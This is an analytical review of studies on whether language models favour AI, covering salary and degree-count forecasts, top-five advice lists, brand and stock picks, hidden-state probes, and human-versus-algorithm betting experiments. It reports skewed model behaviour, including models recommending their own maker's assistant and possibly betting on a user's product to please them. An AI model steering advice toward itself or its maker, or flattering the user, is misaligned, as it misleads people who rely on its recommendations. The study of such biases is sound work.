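Here $\hat{y}$ is the forecast and $y$ is the actual count. If a model forecasts 20 graduates and there are 14, the ratio is 21/15, or 1.4. The experiment's main result is that this ratio was 28.47 percent higher for AI programs than for their matches (confidence interval 12.80 to 46.32). If models were exactly right about an ordinary program with 9 graduates, they would forecast nearly 12 for an AI program of the same size.

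The gap doesn't seem to come from comparing AI with less popular subjects. It is 38.94 percent against computer science alone, although this comparison uses only 84 program-years and the interval runs from 5 to 83 percent. It is 32.56 percent when comparing programs within the same institution, with an interval that barely excludes zero.

#### Programs with no graduates

The zeros strongly affect this measure. Forecasting 3 graduates for a program that had none gives the same error as forecasting 399 for one that had 99, since the ratio is 4 in both cases. It's also impossible to underestimate a zero, so the group with more zeros will tend to look more overestimated.

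Suppose a model forecasts 3 graduates whenever the true number is zero and gets every other program exactly right. If zeros are 18 percentage points more common among the AI programs, the model will show a gap of 28 percent. Matching on the previous year's count should make the groups more similar, but it can't ensure that they have equally many zeros in the forecast year.

Even a forecaster who is right on average can appear to overestimate. If a program is equally likely to have no graduates or 20, the average is 10, so 10 is a sensible forecast. With one added to each count, the ratio of forecast to actual graduates is 11/1 half the time and 11/21 the other half. Averaging the logarithms gives a typical ratio of 2.4, which looks like an overestimate of 140 percent. A program that reliably has 10 graduates would get the same forecast and show no error. If AI programs are harder to predict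 than established computing programs, their graduates would appear to be overestimated more, even without any favoritism toward AI.

#### New programs

AI programs are probably harder to predict, because more of them are new. Before matching, 73 percent of the AI program-years had a record for the previous year, compared with 93 percent of the non-AI ones. A new bachelor's program normally takes several years to produce its first graduates, however many students enroll.

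Matching on whether a previous record exists helps, but programs without one may still differ. A college might have no record for "Information Technology" because it reclassified an old program that already had final-year students, while its AI program was new. For both, the prompt lists the previous year's awards as 0 and separately indicates that no record exists.

When Trabelsi and colleagues kept only the 462 program-years with a previous record, about three quarters of the total, the gap fell by roughly half, to 14.57 percent (interval 0.28 to 30.89). If the overall result is approximately an average of the two groups, the gap among the 146 program-years without a record must be around 85 percent. The models' overestimates of AI programs therefore come largely from programs with no track record.

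This pattern fits a mistaken belief about AI better than a preference for it. A forecaster who knows last year's count can mostly repeat it, but without any information about a program, a forecaster has to rely on beliefs about the field and may expect a subject as popular as AI to attract many students. A preference for AI wouldn't obviously make the gap depend on a program's history. The comparison isn't conclusive, though, because it is between different programs. A more informative test would be to remove the previous year's count from the prompts for established programs and see whether the gap grows.

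### Whether the same models stand out in both tasks

If a general tendency to favor AI were behind both results, we would expect the models with the largest salary gaps to have the largest degree gaps as well. Here are the adjusted results for each model:

| Model | Salary gap (points) | Degree gap (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 18.9 | 25.7 |
| Mistral-Medium-3.5 | 8.8 | 73.5 |
| Grok 4.3 | 8.1 | 8.7 |
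| Claude Sonnet 5 | 8.0 | 91.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 7.4 | 11.9 |
| Qwen3-235B | 5.9 | 9.9 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 5.8 | 22.2 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 5.6 | 7.4 |
| Granite-4.1-30B | 5.0 | 22.8 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 4.6 | 54.5 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 4.6 | 13.1 |

All 22 numbers are positive, but the salary and degree rankings are only weakly related, with a rank correlation of 0.2 (1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relationship). For example, Llama has the second-smallest salary gap but the third-largest degree gap, and Grok has the third-largest salary gap but the second-smallest degree gap.

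The degree results are also much less uniform than the salary results. Every model's salary gap is statistically significant, but only six of the eleven degree gaps are. Without Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral-Medium-3.5, the average degree gap falls from 28.47 to 18.84 percent. With eleven models and wide margins of error, the results don't rule out a shared tendency, but DeepSeek appears to favor AI most in the salary results and Claude in the degree results.

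## Whether topic salience explains the advice results

The salary and degree prompts already name an AI job or program, but in the top-five lists the models bring up AI themselves, so a high inclusion rate could mean only that they mention AI readily. According to the salience hypothesis, AI appears in "best" lists because it is common in the training text and because models tend to answer such questions with topics in the news. The models may still rate AI no higher than comparable fields.

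A simple formula separates salience from approval. Let $p_\text{best}$ be the share of "best" lists that include a field, and $p_\text{worst}$ the share of "worst" lists that do. Then suppose

$$\log\frac{p_\text{best}}{1-p_\text{best}}=s+a,\qquad \log\frac{p_\text{worst}}{1-p_\text{worst}}=s-a$$

Salience, $s$, makes a field more common in both "best" and "worst" lists, while approval, $a$, makes it more common in "best" lists and rarer in "worst" lists. Under the salience hypothesis, AI has a large $s$ and an $a$ no larger than that of comparable fields. Favoritism requires a larger $a$ that the facts don't justify. A "best" list measures only the sum $s+a$, and all 100 prompts in the experiment by Trabelsi and colleagues ask for "best" lists of some kind.

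The salience hypothesis makes some predictions that favoritism doesn't. AI should appear unusually often in lists of the worst options, where a model that favored AI would rarely put it. It should also appear in lists of the most overrated options, but this is a weaker test because a field usually has to be well known to be called overrated.

If topic salience explains the advice results, other much-discussed subjects, such as cybersecurity or renewable energy, should also appear more often than their merits justify. A first check, which requires no new model runs, would be to search the existing 1,100 lists for cybersecurity terms. If cybersecurity appeared nearly as often as AI, that would suggest a general tilt toward much-discussed subjects.

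Finally, wording should matter even when it barely changes the question. Adding "right now" to a question about what to study shouldn't change the best advice much for a student who will graduate in four years, but it may well lead the model to draw on current news.

### Wording effects

There is some evidence for the last prediction. In the revised version of their paper, Trabelsi and colleagues state that models recommend AI more often when prompts use superlatives ("best", "most promising") or refer to the present. They report this second-hand from an anonymous paper still under review, *Where do LLMs learn to recommend AI?*, and don't give the size of the effect.

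The paper's robustness checks show that wording matters somewhat. Each question came in five wordings, which together gave an inclusion rate of 75.18 percent. Leaving out one wording at a time gave rates between 72.05 and 76.70 percent. These figures imply that AI appeared in 193 of 220 lists (88 percent) for the wording with the highest rate and 152 of 220 (69 percent) for the wording with the lowest.

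A difference of 19 percentage points is large for prompts that are supposed to be paraphrases. But a field can be "promising" without being "leading", so a model's answers might differ even if its assessment of AI stayed the same. All five wordings also use a superlative and refer to the present, so the comparison doesn't include a plain question such as "Name five fields of study."

### The hidden-state probe

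The January version of the paper included a more direct test of whether models represent AI differently from other academic fields. Trabelsi and colleagues examined the hidden states of twelve open-weight models. A hidden state is a vector, or list of numbers, that a model computes internally as it processes text. The team compared the vectors for "Artificial Intelligence" and 13 other academic fields with those for positive, neutral and negative generic phrases about academic fields.

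The comparison used cosine similarity,

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. AI came closest to the positive phrases, but it also came closest to the neutral and the negative ones. Trabelsi and colleagues took this to mean that AI is central in the models' representations regardless of tone.

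If the probe measured approval, we would expect AI to be close to the positive phrases and far from the negative ones. Being close to all of them looks much more like salience. It could also be *hubness*, a common problem with high-dimensional vectors. Some vectors, called hubs, are close to many others, often because they lie near the middle of the collection. A hub will come first in many comparisons, whatever they are about.

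Here is an invented example with only three dimensions. The first stands for whatever all text about academic fields has in common, the second runs from negative to positive, and the third covers everything else. Let the positive, neutral and negative phrases be (3, 1, 0), (3, 0, 0) and (3, −1, 0). Let AI be (4, 0, 1) and nursing (2, 1, 2). The similarities are:

| Invented example | Positive | Neutral | Negative |
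|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.92 |
| Nursing | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.53 |

AI ranks first in every column, but rankings within columns can't show approval. That requires subtracting the negative column from the positive one, which gives 0.21 for nursing and zero for AI.

The three results also aren't really independent. "Best" and "worst" occur in similar sentences, so a positive and a negative phrase about academic fields may have nearly the same vector. The field closest to one will then usually be closest to the other.

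The probe is therefore evidence against interpreting AI's position as approval, but only weak evidence for salience. AI could be a hub because of how often its words occur or because of a quirk in how the models represent the phrase. A useful control would compare the same fields with phrases about something unrelated, such as cooking. If AI were still closest to those phrases, its position would have little to do with academic fields. The revised version omits the probe.

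### Brands

In Parikh's brand experiment, the brand a model names by default measures salience, and its final pick comes closer to measuring approval. In 26 of 42 categories, the brand that models picked most often differed from the one they named most often. For example, they named Chrome and WhatsApp most often but picked Firefox and Signal most often. A model's default brand made up 89 percent of its answers when the prompt said "name", 57 percent when it asked for a single recommendation, and 31 percent when the model picked from its own recommendations.

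This is a problem for the simplest version of the salience hypothesis, in which models just recommend whatever comes up first. But the default brand still appeared in 83 percent of the recommendation lists. The inclusion rate for AI also measures how often an option appears in a list, so salience could explain why AI is in so many lists even if it couldn't explain a model's final choice.

The brand results also show that a subject can be salient in one context and not in another. Parikh tested a base model, which has learned to predict text but hasn't yet been trained as an assistant. It completed "A well-known web browser is" with Chrome in 10 of 20 samples, and "If you want a good web browser, I recommend" with Firefox in 13. Some names are especially common in text that gives advice, and a model can reproduce that pattern without comparing browsers. Models could favor AI for the same reason,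 since articles about promising degrees and careers mention it so often.

### Stock picks

If salience drives advice, it should also affect investments that have nothing to do with AI. In *Exposing Product Bias in LLM Investment Recommendation*, Zhi, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave seven models 16,200 prompts describing details such as budget, time horizon and attitude to risk. Every model had Microsoft among its top three stocks by amount invested, and six of the seven had Apple in their top two. Qwen-Plus put 31.57 percent of its stock money into Apple, far more than a broad index fund would.

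Zhi and colleagues suggest that the training text contains too much about well-known companies. This seems plausible, but they didn't measure how often each company appears in that text. The models could also be picking large, profitable companies as the safer choice. In either case, the picks don't show whether the models favor AI. Microsoft sells both AI and office software, and a model may recommend it for either reason or because it's large.

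The same experiment contains a better test of whether being widely discussed is enough for models to favor a topic. When the models divided money among stocks, mutual funds, savings and cryptocurrencies, all seven gave the smallest share to cryptocurrencies, even though these are widely discussed. If salience has an effect there, the models' caution about risk outweighs it. However, a model can include a salient but risky option in a top-five list without allocating any money to it.

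Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Your AI, Not Your View*, removed the need to bring up a stock at all. They gave six models equal numbers of arguments for buying and selling each of 427 large American stocks, with every argument predicting a price change of 5 percent. Each model decided ten times per stock, and its preference score was

$$\pi=\left|\frac{N_\text{buy}-N_\text{sell}}{10}\right|$$

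Because the score is an absolute value, a model that always buys a stock scores 1, and so does a model that always sells it. A model that flipped a coin would score about 0.25 on average. DeepSeek-V3 had its highest score in technology, at 0.84, but that doesn't show whether it tended to buy or sell technology stocks. None of the other five models had its highest score in technology.

DeepSeek-V3's scores averaged 0.86 for the largest quarter of companies and 0.67 for the smallest, and several other models showed a weaker version of the same pattern. Lee and colleagues attribute it to the greater amount of training text about large companies. If they are right, more training text about a company can make a model's views of it firmer without making them more favorable.

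The evidence on whether models chase trends is mixed. Lee and colleagues found that most models preferred contrarian arguments for betting against a stock's recent price movement. The University of St.Gallen's *Be careful! Financial advice from AI comes with risks* (2025) describes an experiment in which three models built portfolios for fictional investors and often chose stocks that had recently been heavily traded. These findings can both be true, because investors trade a stock heavily when it crashes as well as when it soars, and salience can affect a model more when it picks stocks from memory than when it judges a stock given in the prompt.

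The portfolios in that experiment were also overweight in technology and consumer goods, and had about 93 percent of their money in American stocks, compared with 59 percent in a global index fund. The overweight in technology is the closest any of these results comes to an overweight in AI, but many technology companies do little with AI.

More realistic questions bring out different defaults. In *AI Financial Advice* (2026), people wrote their own questions about money, and the advice mostly followed the topics they raised. But 84 percent of the answers discussed keeping cash available, usually as an emergency fund, when only 6 percent of the people had mentioned it. A generic request for the top investment themes "right now" would not elicit such unfashionable advice.

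None of these experiments reports how much of the recommended money went into AI. To measure it, one could score each company by the share of its revenue that comes from AI, then compare the average score of a model's portfolio with that of an index fund. One would also have to compare the companies in the portfolio with others of the same size. Many of the biggest companies sell AI, so a model that tends to pick big companies would otherwise appear to favor AI.

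### What salience leaves unexplained

The salary results are difficult to explain by salience alone. In the title swap, the job title already mentioned AI, so the models didn't have to bring it up, yet the AI title raised their estimates by more than the recorded premium. It isn't obvious why a topic's prominence would raise salary estimates unless the models also associated the topic with high pay, which would be a belief about AI, whether mistaken or not.

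Trabelsi and colleagues cite a survey-based comparison by Bojic, Seychell and Cabarkapa (2025) in which models expressed more positive attitudes than humans did toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical AI that could do most intellectual work as well as people can. Every question in such a survey is already about AGI, so salience can't explain a positive answer, which makes the survey better evidence of approval than any top-five list.

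But it isn't evidence that the approval is specific to AI. Models might be just as positive about gene therapy or space travel, since their developers train them to be friendly and constructive. Someone can also be optimistic about AGI and still advise a particular student to become a nurse.

There is some evidence that models' preferences carry over into their advice. In another experiment that Trabelsi and colleagues cite, researchers measured five leading models' preferences among various entities in two ways. When simulated users then asked for advice about donations, all five models' advice matched those preferences. Advice may therefore reflect more than which topics come up first. The experiment doesn't show that models prefer AI to other fields, but the same method could test this. A researcher would have a model choose between pairs such as AI and medicine, then check whether these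 choices predict its top-five lists better than the fields it names when simply asked to list some.

The models that list AI most often also aren't the ones that overestimate it most. Across the eleven models, the rank correlation of AI inclusion is about −0.16 with the salary gap and about −0.26 with the degree gap. DeepSeek-V4-Flash has by far the largest salary gap but included AI in only 71 percent of its lists, while Gemini 3.5 Flash has the smallest gap and included AI in 82 percent. With so few models, a moderate positive relationship is still possible, but the results fit rather well with the idea that the lists reflect salience and the estimates reflect something else, such as mistaken beliefs about pay.

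### Possible causes

Either salience or approval could come from several stages of training. The most obvious source is pretraining text. If that text is full of articles recommending AI careers, a base model should already complete "The most promising career is" with AI. The browser example shows that base models can pick up recommendations from pretraining text. The anonymous paper *Where do LLMs learn to recommend AI?* may contain a comparable test for AI as a field. Trabelsi and colleagues describe it as tracing the origins of AI recommendations, but they don't report what it found.

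Models' tendency to recommend AI could grow stronger as model-written text enters the training data of later models. Newer models would then recommend AI more often, but the growing amount that people write about AI could have the same effect. Separating the two explanations would require comparing models trained with and without model-written text.

#### Preference tuning

Developers also train models on pairs of answers, one marked better than the other. One method, direct preference optimization, raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one. If this training rewards ambitious-sounding answers, as Trabelsi and colleagues suggest, models should favor AI along with any other field that sounds like growth. They cite research finding that models' everyday advice puts exploration and growth ahead of benevolence and connection.

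Parikh examined three open models whose developer released a copy after each stage of training. Preference optimization raised the probability of the widely picked brand over the default brand by 11 to 24 percentage points. The training data contained almost nothing about these brands. Parikh searched one set of 260,000 answer pairs for advice requests in the relevant categories and found the widely picked brand named in only three of the better answers and one of the worse ones. Preference optimization also changed choices that didn't involve brands. When asked to choose a sauce, one model picked pesto 27 percent of the time before this stage and 67 percent after.

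Preference tuning could therefore change how often models recommend AI even if nobody rated an answer about AI. The direction of the change is much less clear. For brands, the training tended to increase recommendations of options that were less obvious choices for the base model. AI is a very obvious answer to a question about promising fields, so the same tendency would make models recommend it less often.

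On the other hand, a model that rates training answers may make the trained model more likely to recommend the same things it does. GPT-4o rated the answers used to train Tulu 3, one of the three open models, and preference optimization moved Tulu's picks 8 points toward the brands that GPT-4o recommends (90 percent interval 2 to 14). If many developers used judges that tend to recommend AI, their models might all come to recommend it too. This would help explain why models from different companies give such similar lists, although similar training text would also help explain it.

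#### Assistant identity

Models may instead recommend AI because they have learned that they are AI. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) counted phrases such as "As an AI language model" in training data. That phrase occurs 0.28 times per billion tokens in Dolma, a large text collection for the first stage of training, and never in the 383 billion tokens of the Pile, another collection. It occurs 2,664 times per billion tokens in a set of instructions and answers used for later training. Models therefore learn to speak as an AI almost entirely in the later stages.

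If the identity explanation is right, recommendations of AI should increase at the instruction stage, which usually comes before preference optimization. They should increase afterwards if preference tuning matters. Parikh's three open models would allow this comparison, with the top-five prompts replacing the brand questions. The stages need separate tests because a base model and a finished assistant differ in both identity and preference tuning. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the humans, not the data*, compared seven base models with their finished versions and traced geopolitical bias to the later training. The same comparison for pro-AI bias would narrow down the cause but wouldn't isolate identity.

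It already looks unlikely that models recommend AI because a system prompt identifies them as AI assistants, which is one version of the identity explanation. The system message in the top-five experiment contains only instructions to answer directly and format the list a certain way, with no mention of AI. The researchers ran the seven open-weight models themselves on cloud servers, and these models still included AI in almost three quarters of their lists.

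The evidence is clearer that models favor their own maker's assistant. When Parikh asked models to recommend an AI assistant, Anthropic's models recommended Claude in 92 percent of answers, compared with 15 percent for other companies' models. But Google's models recommended Google's search engine and browser less often than other companies' models did, so models don't generally favor their maker's products. The assistant recommendations also don't show a preference for AI over anything else, because every option was an AI assistant.

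*Value Leakage* (2026) contains a related test for forecasts. It asks models how likely an AI bubble is to burst. The prompt either mentions no investment or mentions one in Anthropic, Meta, Google, DeepSeek, OpenAI or xAI. A model that gave a lower probability when the prompt named its own maker would show own-company bias. This would again be different from favoring AI as a field, since all six companies build AI. Testing for favoritism toward the field would require adding companies from other industries and asking about bubbles there.

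### A test with "best" and "worst" lists

The most useful experiment would compare AI with another fashionable field in both kinds of list. Suppose a researcher chooses biotechnology and asks a model for 200 lists of the five best fields to study and 200 lists of the five worst. All the numbers in this table are invented:

| Invented result | AI in "best" | AI in "worst" | Biotech in "best" | Biotech in "worst" |
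|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salience | 90% | 60% | 60% | 20% |
| Approval | 90% | 20% | 60% | 20% |
| Less approval than biotech | 90% | 75% | 60% | 20% |

AI appears in 90 percent of the "best" lists in all three rows, so an experiment with only those lists would show no difference between the rows.

Odds, the number of lists that include a field divided by the number that don't, are better for this comparison than percentages, because a field already at 90 percent has little room to rise. In the first row, AI's odds are 9 in the "best" lists (90 to 10) and 1.5 in the "worst" lists (60 to 40), a ratio of 6. Biotechnology's odds are 1.5 and 0.25, also a ratio of 6. By the formula at the start of this section, the ratio equals $e^{2a}$, so the model approves of both fields equally and AI is just more salient.

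In the second row, AI's ratio rises to 36 while biotechnology's stays at 6, so the model favors AI over biotechnology. In the third row, AI's ratio is only 3, so the model favors biotechnology over AI, even though AI appears in far more of its "best" lists.

With 200 independent lists for each question, the comparison between the two ratios would be uncertain by a factor of about two in either direction. That is precise enough to tell 36 from 6, but detecting a small difference in approval would require more lists. The researcher would have to run the model at a temperature above zero, because at zero each wording would produce much the same list every time.

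AI appeared in nearly all of the study lists that Trabelsi and colleagues collected, and odds become very unstable near 100 percent. Asking for two fields instead of five would leave more room for differences. The dictionaries must also be equally broad. Their AI dictionary includes "prompt engineering" and "neural networks", so the one for biotechnology should include terms like "gene editing".

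Articles about the worst degrees also focus on different subjects, mostly low-paying ones, than articles about the best, and these may crowd out both AI and biotechnology. The comparison between the two fields still works if this lowers the odds of both by the same factor, but not if it affects one more. Repeating the test with "most overrated", "riskiest" and several comparison fields would help.

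A larger ratio for AI would not show whether the model is right to approve of it. To test that, the researcher would need to compare AI with a field that has similar pay and job prospects, or give the model the figures for both fields and see whether the difference remains.

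## How models bet between a human expert and an algorithm

Bo, Mok and Anderson (2026), in *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*, tested whether language models favor a human expert or an algorithm for a task. Eight models from 2024 gave the human higher trust ratings. But when they saw both sources' past predictions and had to bet $100 on one, most of them bet on the algorithm too often. In January 2026, Bo and colleagues repeated both experiments with six newer models, which on average rated the two almost equally and mostly bet on the better source.

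*Algorithm aversion* is the tendency to trust algorithms less than humans, and *algorithm appreciation* is the opposite. The classic study of aversion, *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), found that people avoid an algorithm after watching it make predictions, even if they saw it outperform a human. People lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person who makes the same mistake.

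### Trust ratings

The rating experiment covered 27 tasks, from estimating air traffic to recommending music. All but one came from *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion* (Castelo, Lehmann and Bos, 2019), which found that people trust algorithms less for tasks that seem subjective. Bo and colleagues asked each model to rate, from 1 (no trust) to 100 (high trust), how much it would trust, for example, "a journalist" and "an algorithm" to write a news article. Each model rated every task 100 times, with no information about how well the expert or the algorithm performs.

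All eight models trusted the human more on average. The mean gap ranged from 5.14 points for Claude 3 Sonnet to 30.68 for the larger Llama 3 model. Five models trusted the human significantly more on every task, whereas the people in the original research were averse to algorithms on 77 percent of tasks. The models also tended to have larger gaps on the tasks where people did, so they may well have learned the pattern from human writing.

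The comparison was slightly unfair to the algorithm, because the human always had a relevant profession while the algorithm was called only "an algorithm". So Bo and colleagues also tried more specific names, such as "autonomous driving algorithm". This narrowed the gap, but every model still trusted the human significantly more.

These ratings, like the top-five lists, have no correct answer to compare them with, but the betting experiment does. Trusting a pilot more than an unspecified algorithm to fly a plane, for example, may be perfectly sensible.

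### The $100 bet

The bets covered six tasks, including predicting heart disease, student performance and whether an offender will reoffend. Each prompt listed ten past cases, with the human's prediction, the algorithm's prediction and the outcome. One of the two was 90 percent accurate and the other 50 percent, no better than chance. The model had to bet $100 on which one would get the next case right. For each task, a model received 100 prompts in which the algorithm was more accurate and 100 in which the human was.

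A model that always bets on the better source will therefore choose the algorithm 100 times and the human 100 times. Suppose instead that a model bets on the algorithm in 95 of the 100 cases where the algorithm is better, but on the human in only 55 of the 100 cases where the human is better. It bets on the algorithm in the other 45, so the algorithm gets 140 of the 200 bets, or 70 percent. An uneven split means that the model bets correctly more often when one source has the better record than when the other does. An even split doesn't show that the model bets well, though, since a model that bets at random would also split its bets about evenly.

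The models bet on the algorithm 69.9 percent of the time for student performance and 69.6 percent for reoffending. Heart disease had the most even split, with 52.8 percent of bets on the algorithm, 34.6 percent on the human and the rest neutral. As in the example, subtracting the human's share from the algorithm's shows how much more often the models backed the better source when it was the algorithm than when it was the human. The gap was about 18 percentage points for heart disease and at least 40 for student performance.

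In 35 of the 48 combinations of eight models and six tasks, the model was significantly more likely to back the better source when that source was the algorithm. In three, it was significantly more likely to do so when the better source was the human, and the other ten showed no significant difference. In the reoffending task, the smaller Llama 3 model always bet on the algorithm, even when the human was right far more often.

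GPT-4 Turbo usually picked the better source when it picked one, which makes it look like an exception. However, neutral answers made up 9.9 percent of the total and 94 percent of them came from GPT-4 Turbo, so it gave no preference in about three quarters of its answers. Bo and colleagues excluded neutral answers when they calculated how often each model was right, so GPT-4 Turbo's good result covers only the remaining quarter.

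#### Whether a prior belief could justify the bets

Some initial trust in the algorithm would be reasonable, because algorithms often do forecast better than people, as Dietvorst and colleagues note. But it would take a very strong prior belief to justify betting on an algorithm with the worse record. Suppose someone starts out knowing nothing about the human and sees 9 correct predictions out of 10. A standard estimate adds one success and one failure to the record, which puts the human's accuracy at 10/12, or 83 percent. The algorithm got 5 out of 10. To estimate its accuracy at 83 percent too, the person would need prior evidence equivalent to 45 correct predictions out of 50:

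$$\frac{45+5}{50+10}=\frac{10}{12}$$

That is five times as much evidence as the prompt contains, and the prompt gives no other information about how accurate this algorithm is.

The wording may also have favored the algorithm. The heart disease prompt begins "We've built an algorithm and asked a cardiologist", so a model that tends to please the user might bet on the user's product. Bo and colleagues checked for other problems with the prompt by replacing the human with a second algorithm in two tasks. The models then showed no consistent preference for either algorithm, except for GPT-3.5 Turbo in one task. The prompt's format is therefore unlikely to have caused the original result, but the check doesn't show whether the models responded to the word "algorithm" or to the hint about who built it.

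### The 2026 results

The newer models were GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and two Llama 4 models. In the rating experiment, only GPT-5 had a significant average gap, giving the algorithm higher trust ratings than the human expert (p = 0.04). This is weak evidence by itself, because testing six models with no real gap would produce at least one significant result about a quarter of the time.

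However, all six models rated the algorithm higher more often than expected by chance. This can happen even when the average gap is near zero. For example, if a model rates the algorithm 5 points higher on 18 tasks and the human 10 points higher on the other 9, the average gap is zero but the algorithm is rated higher on two thirds of the tasks. The newer models still preferred human experts for subjective and interpretive tasks.

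The bets changed much more. Bo and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to the old and new results, with separate terms for the larger and smaller models from each developer. Converting their coefficients into probabilities gives the following rates of betting on the better source in a typical task:

| Models | Human is better | Algorithm is better |
|---|---|---|
| 2024, smaller | 31.4% | 77.9% |
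| 2024, larger | 67.7% | 96.6% |
| 2026 rerun, smaller | 93.4% | 98.4% |
| 2026 rerun, larger | 96.5% | 99.6% |

When the human expert was better than the algorithm, the smaller models from 2024 still bet on the algorithm more than two thirds of the time, while their successors bet on the human more than 93 percent of the time. The remaining difference between the columns is no longer statistically significant (p = 0.06).

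But the newer models may have improved only at reading the records, and may still favor the algorithm when they can't tell which source is better. To see how this could work, suppose a model reads the records correctly with probability $r$ and then bets on the better source. Otherwise it ignores them and bets on the algorithm with probability $d$. Its chances of betting on the better source are then

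$$P(\text{correct}\mid\text{algorithm better})=r+(1-r)d$$

$$P(\text{correct}\mid\text{human better})=r+(1-r)(1-d)$$

For the smaller models, these equations give an $r$ that rises from 9 percent in 2024 to 92 percent in the rerun, while $d$ rises only from 76 to 80 percent. For the larger models, $r$ rises from 64 to 96 percent and $d$ falls from 91 to 89 percent. On this account, the models learned to count correct predictions, and their default barely changed.

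The estimates of $d$ for the newer models are very uncertain because they come from few mistakes, and other explanations could fit the same four rows. A better test would give the human and the algorithm equally good records, such as 7 correct predictions out of 10 each. Reading the records more carefully then wouldn't help a model choose, so any consistent preference would have to come from its default.

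### Why ratings and bets might disagree

All eight of the 2024 models sided with the human more often in their ratings than in their bets, with a median ratio of 2.62. Bo and colleagues describe this as a gap between stated and revealed preferences. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) defines a model's stated preferences as the principles it expresses in response to general prompts, and its revealed preferences as the pattern of its decisions in concrete situations. The bets count as revealed preferences by this definition. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) used a stricter standard, requiring twenty models to perform the tasks they chose. The bets wouldn't meet that standard, because the $100 was imaginary and the models didn't have to do anything after betting.

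People's opinions of advisers can also differ from what they do with the advice. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), people preferred AI advice to human advice, but neither kind changed how much they donated.

A more basic problem is that the betting prompts included past predictions and the rating prompts didn't, so the switch from human to algorithm could be due to the past predictions, the bet or both. Bo and colleagues acknowledge that they followed the earlier human experiments instead of designing directly comparable prompts. Testing a bet without past predictions and a trust rating with them would separate these explanations.

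The size of the gap also depends on how models are allowed to answer. Bo and colleagues counted any higher rating for the human as choosing the human, so 75 against 74 counts the same as 90 against 30. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) shows how much such decisions can matter by comparing stated and revealed values in 24 models. When one large Llama model had to choose a side in every question, the correlation between its stated and revealed rankings was about 0.2. Allowing it to answer "equal preference" or "depends" when stating its values raised the correlation to about 0.7. When models could also give these answers in the concrete dilemmas, many correlations fell to around zero or below.

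In the 2026 rerun, the gap reversed, with the newer models siding with the human less often in their ratings than in their bets. The reversal is mostly a result of their betting well rather than a new inconsistency. A model that always bets on the better source chooses the human exactly half the time, so the gap reverses if it rates the human higher in fewer than half of the comparisons.

#### Deference to experts

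The older models may have trusted humans more because the prompts called the humans experts. In *Who Endorsed It?* (2026), models' answers shifted more when the person endorsing an answer had more expertise, whether or not that answer was correct. *Authority Bias in Language Models* (2026) found that attributing a wrong answer to a "verified source" overturned 45 to 88 percent of correct trivia answers in seven of eight models.

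Bajaj and Tiganj (2026), in *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, tested the influence of human experts separately from that of other humans. They gave four models yes-or-no questions and told them how others had answered. When nine experts all gave the same wrong answer to a reading question, the models agreed with it 36.5 percent of the time, compared with 16 percent when the answer came from nine other LLMs. Nine friends had about the same influence as nine LLMs.

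In the next test, one human and one LLM disagreed. The models rarely changed their original answers, but when they did, they sided with a human expert over the LLM 81 to 95 percent of the time, depending on the type of question. They sided with a friend over the LLM only 28 to 40 percent of the time. If the models had simply trusted humans more, they should also have sided with the friend most of the time.

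Deference to experts doesn't explain the bets by itself, since the expert in the heart disease task was a cardiologist even when the models bet against her. It might explain why that task had the most even split, if a cardiologist carries more authority than the admissions officer or probation officer in the other tasks.

#### Associations with prediction

Models may also associate algorithms with numerical prediction. Castelo, Bos and Lehmann explain in *Let the Machine Decide* that people see logic as shared by humans and machines, but think machines lack emotion and intuition. A model trained on human text could pick up the same idea. It might then associate a question about trusting a matchmaker with human judgment, but associate the same task with algorithms when shown a table of the matchmaker's hits and misses.

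Some evidence suggests that context can change a model's trust in this way. Liu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language model outputs exhibit algorithm aversion?*, found that GPT-3.5 trusted algorithmic tools less for decisions with human-centered objectives and more for those with machine-centered ones. But heart disease was the algorithms' worst result, when it should have been one of their best if they simply did better on objective tasks.

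#### Poor reading of the examples

Some of the older models may have failed to identify which source was better. This would explain why clear evidence so often failed to change their bets, and why the larger models did better. It doesn't explain the direction of their mistakes, because a model that misread the records at random would overlook a better algorithm as often as a better human. Something else must also have influenced the bets, such as an association between algorithms and prediction.

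### Whether this is favoritism toward AI

The word "algorithm" covers AI systems like ChatGPT, but also autopilots, weather models and simple statistical formulas, many of which have long records of doing the tasks in these experiments. Bo and colleagues therefore repeated the trust ratings with "LLM agent" in place of "algorithm". The models gave the LLM agent even lower trust ratings than the algorithm, so the gap in favor of the human grew.

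This is some evidence against the idea that models favor AIs because they are AIs themselves, since the LLM agent is the option most like them. But it doesn't rule out such a preference, because a model could favor LLMs and still believe they are bad at most of the 27 tasks. *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion* (Antoniou, 2025) applies this distinction between beliefs and tastes to people's aversion to algorithms. A trust rating combines the two, while a bet on the next prediction should depend only on beliefs about ability, and the chosen party gains nothing from the bet, unlike in a trust game.

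Outside of prediction, there is more direct evidence that the label "AI" can count against a source. Haverals and Martin (2025), in *The human-authorship halo*, had people and thirteen models compare passages by the French writer Raymond Queneau with versions by GPT-4 and choose which better matched a given style. The models chose the AI version 49.4 percent of the time without labels, 29.8 percent with correct labels and 64.1 percent with the labels swapped. Labeling thus shifted the models' choices by 34.3 percentage points toward the passage labeled human, compared with 13.7 points for people.

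Queneau's fame doesn't seem to explain the bias, which was about as large with the plain labels "AI-authored" and "Human-authored". The bias is also hard to justify as a belief about ability, since the judges could read both passages and who wrote them has no bearing on which one better matches a style.

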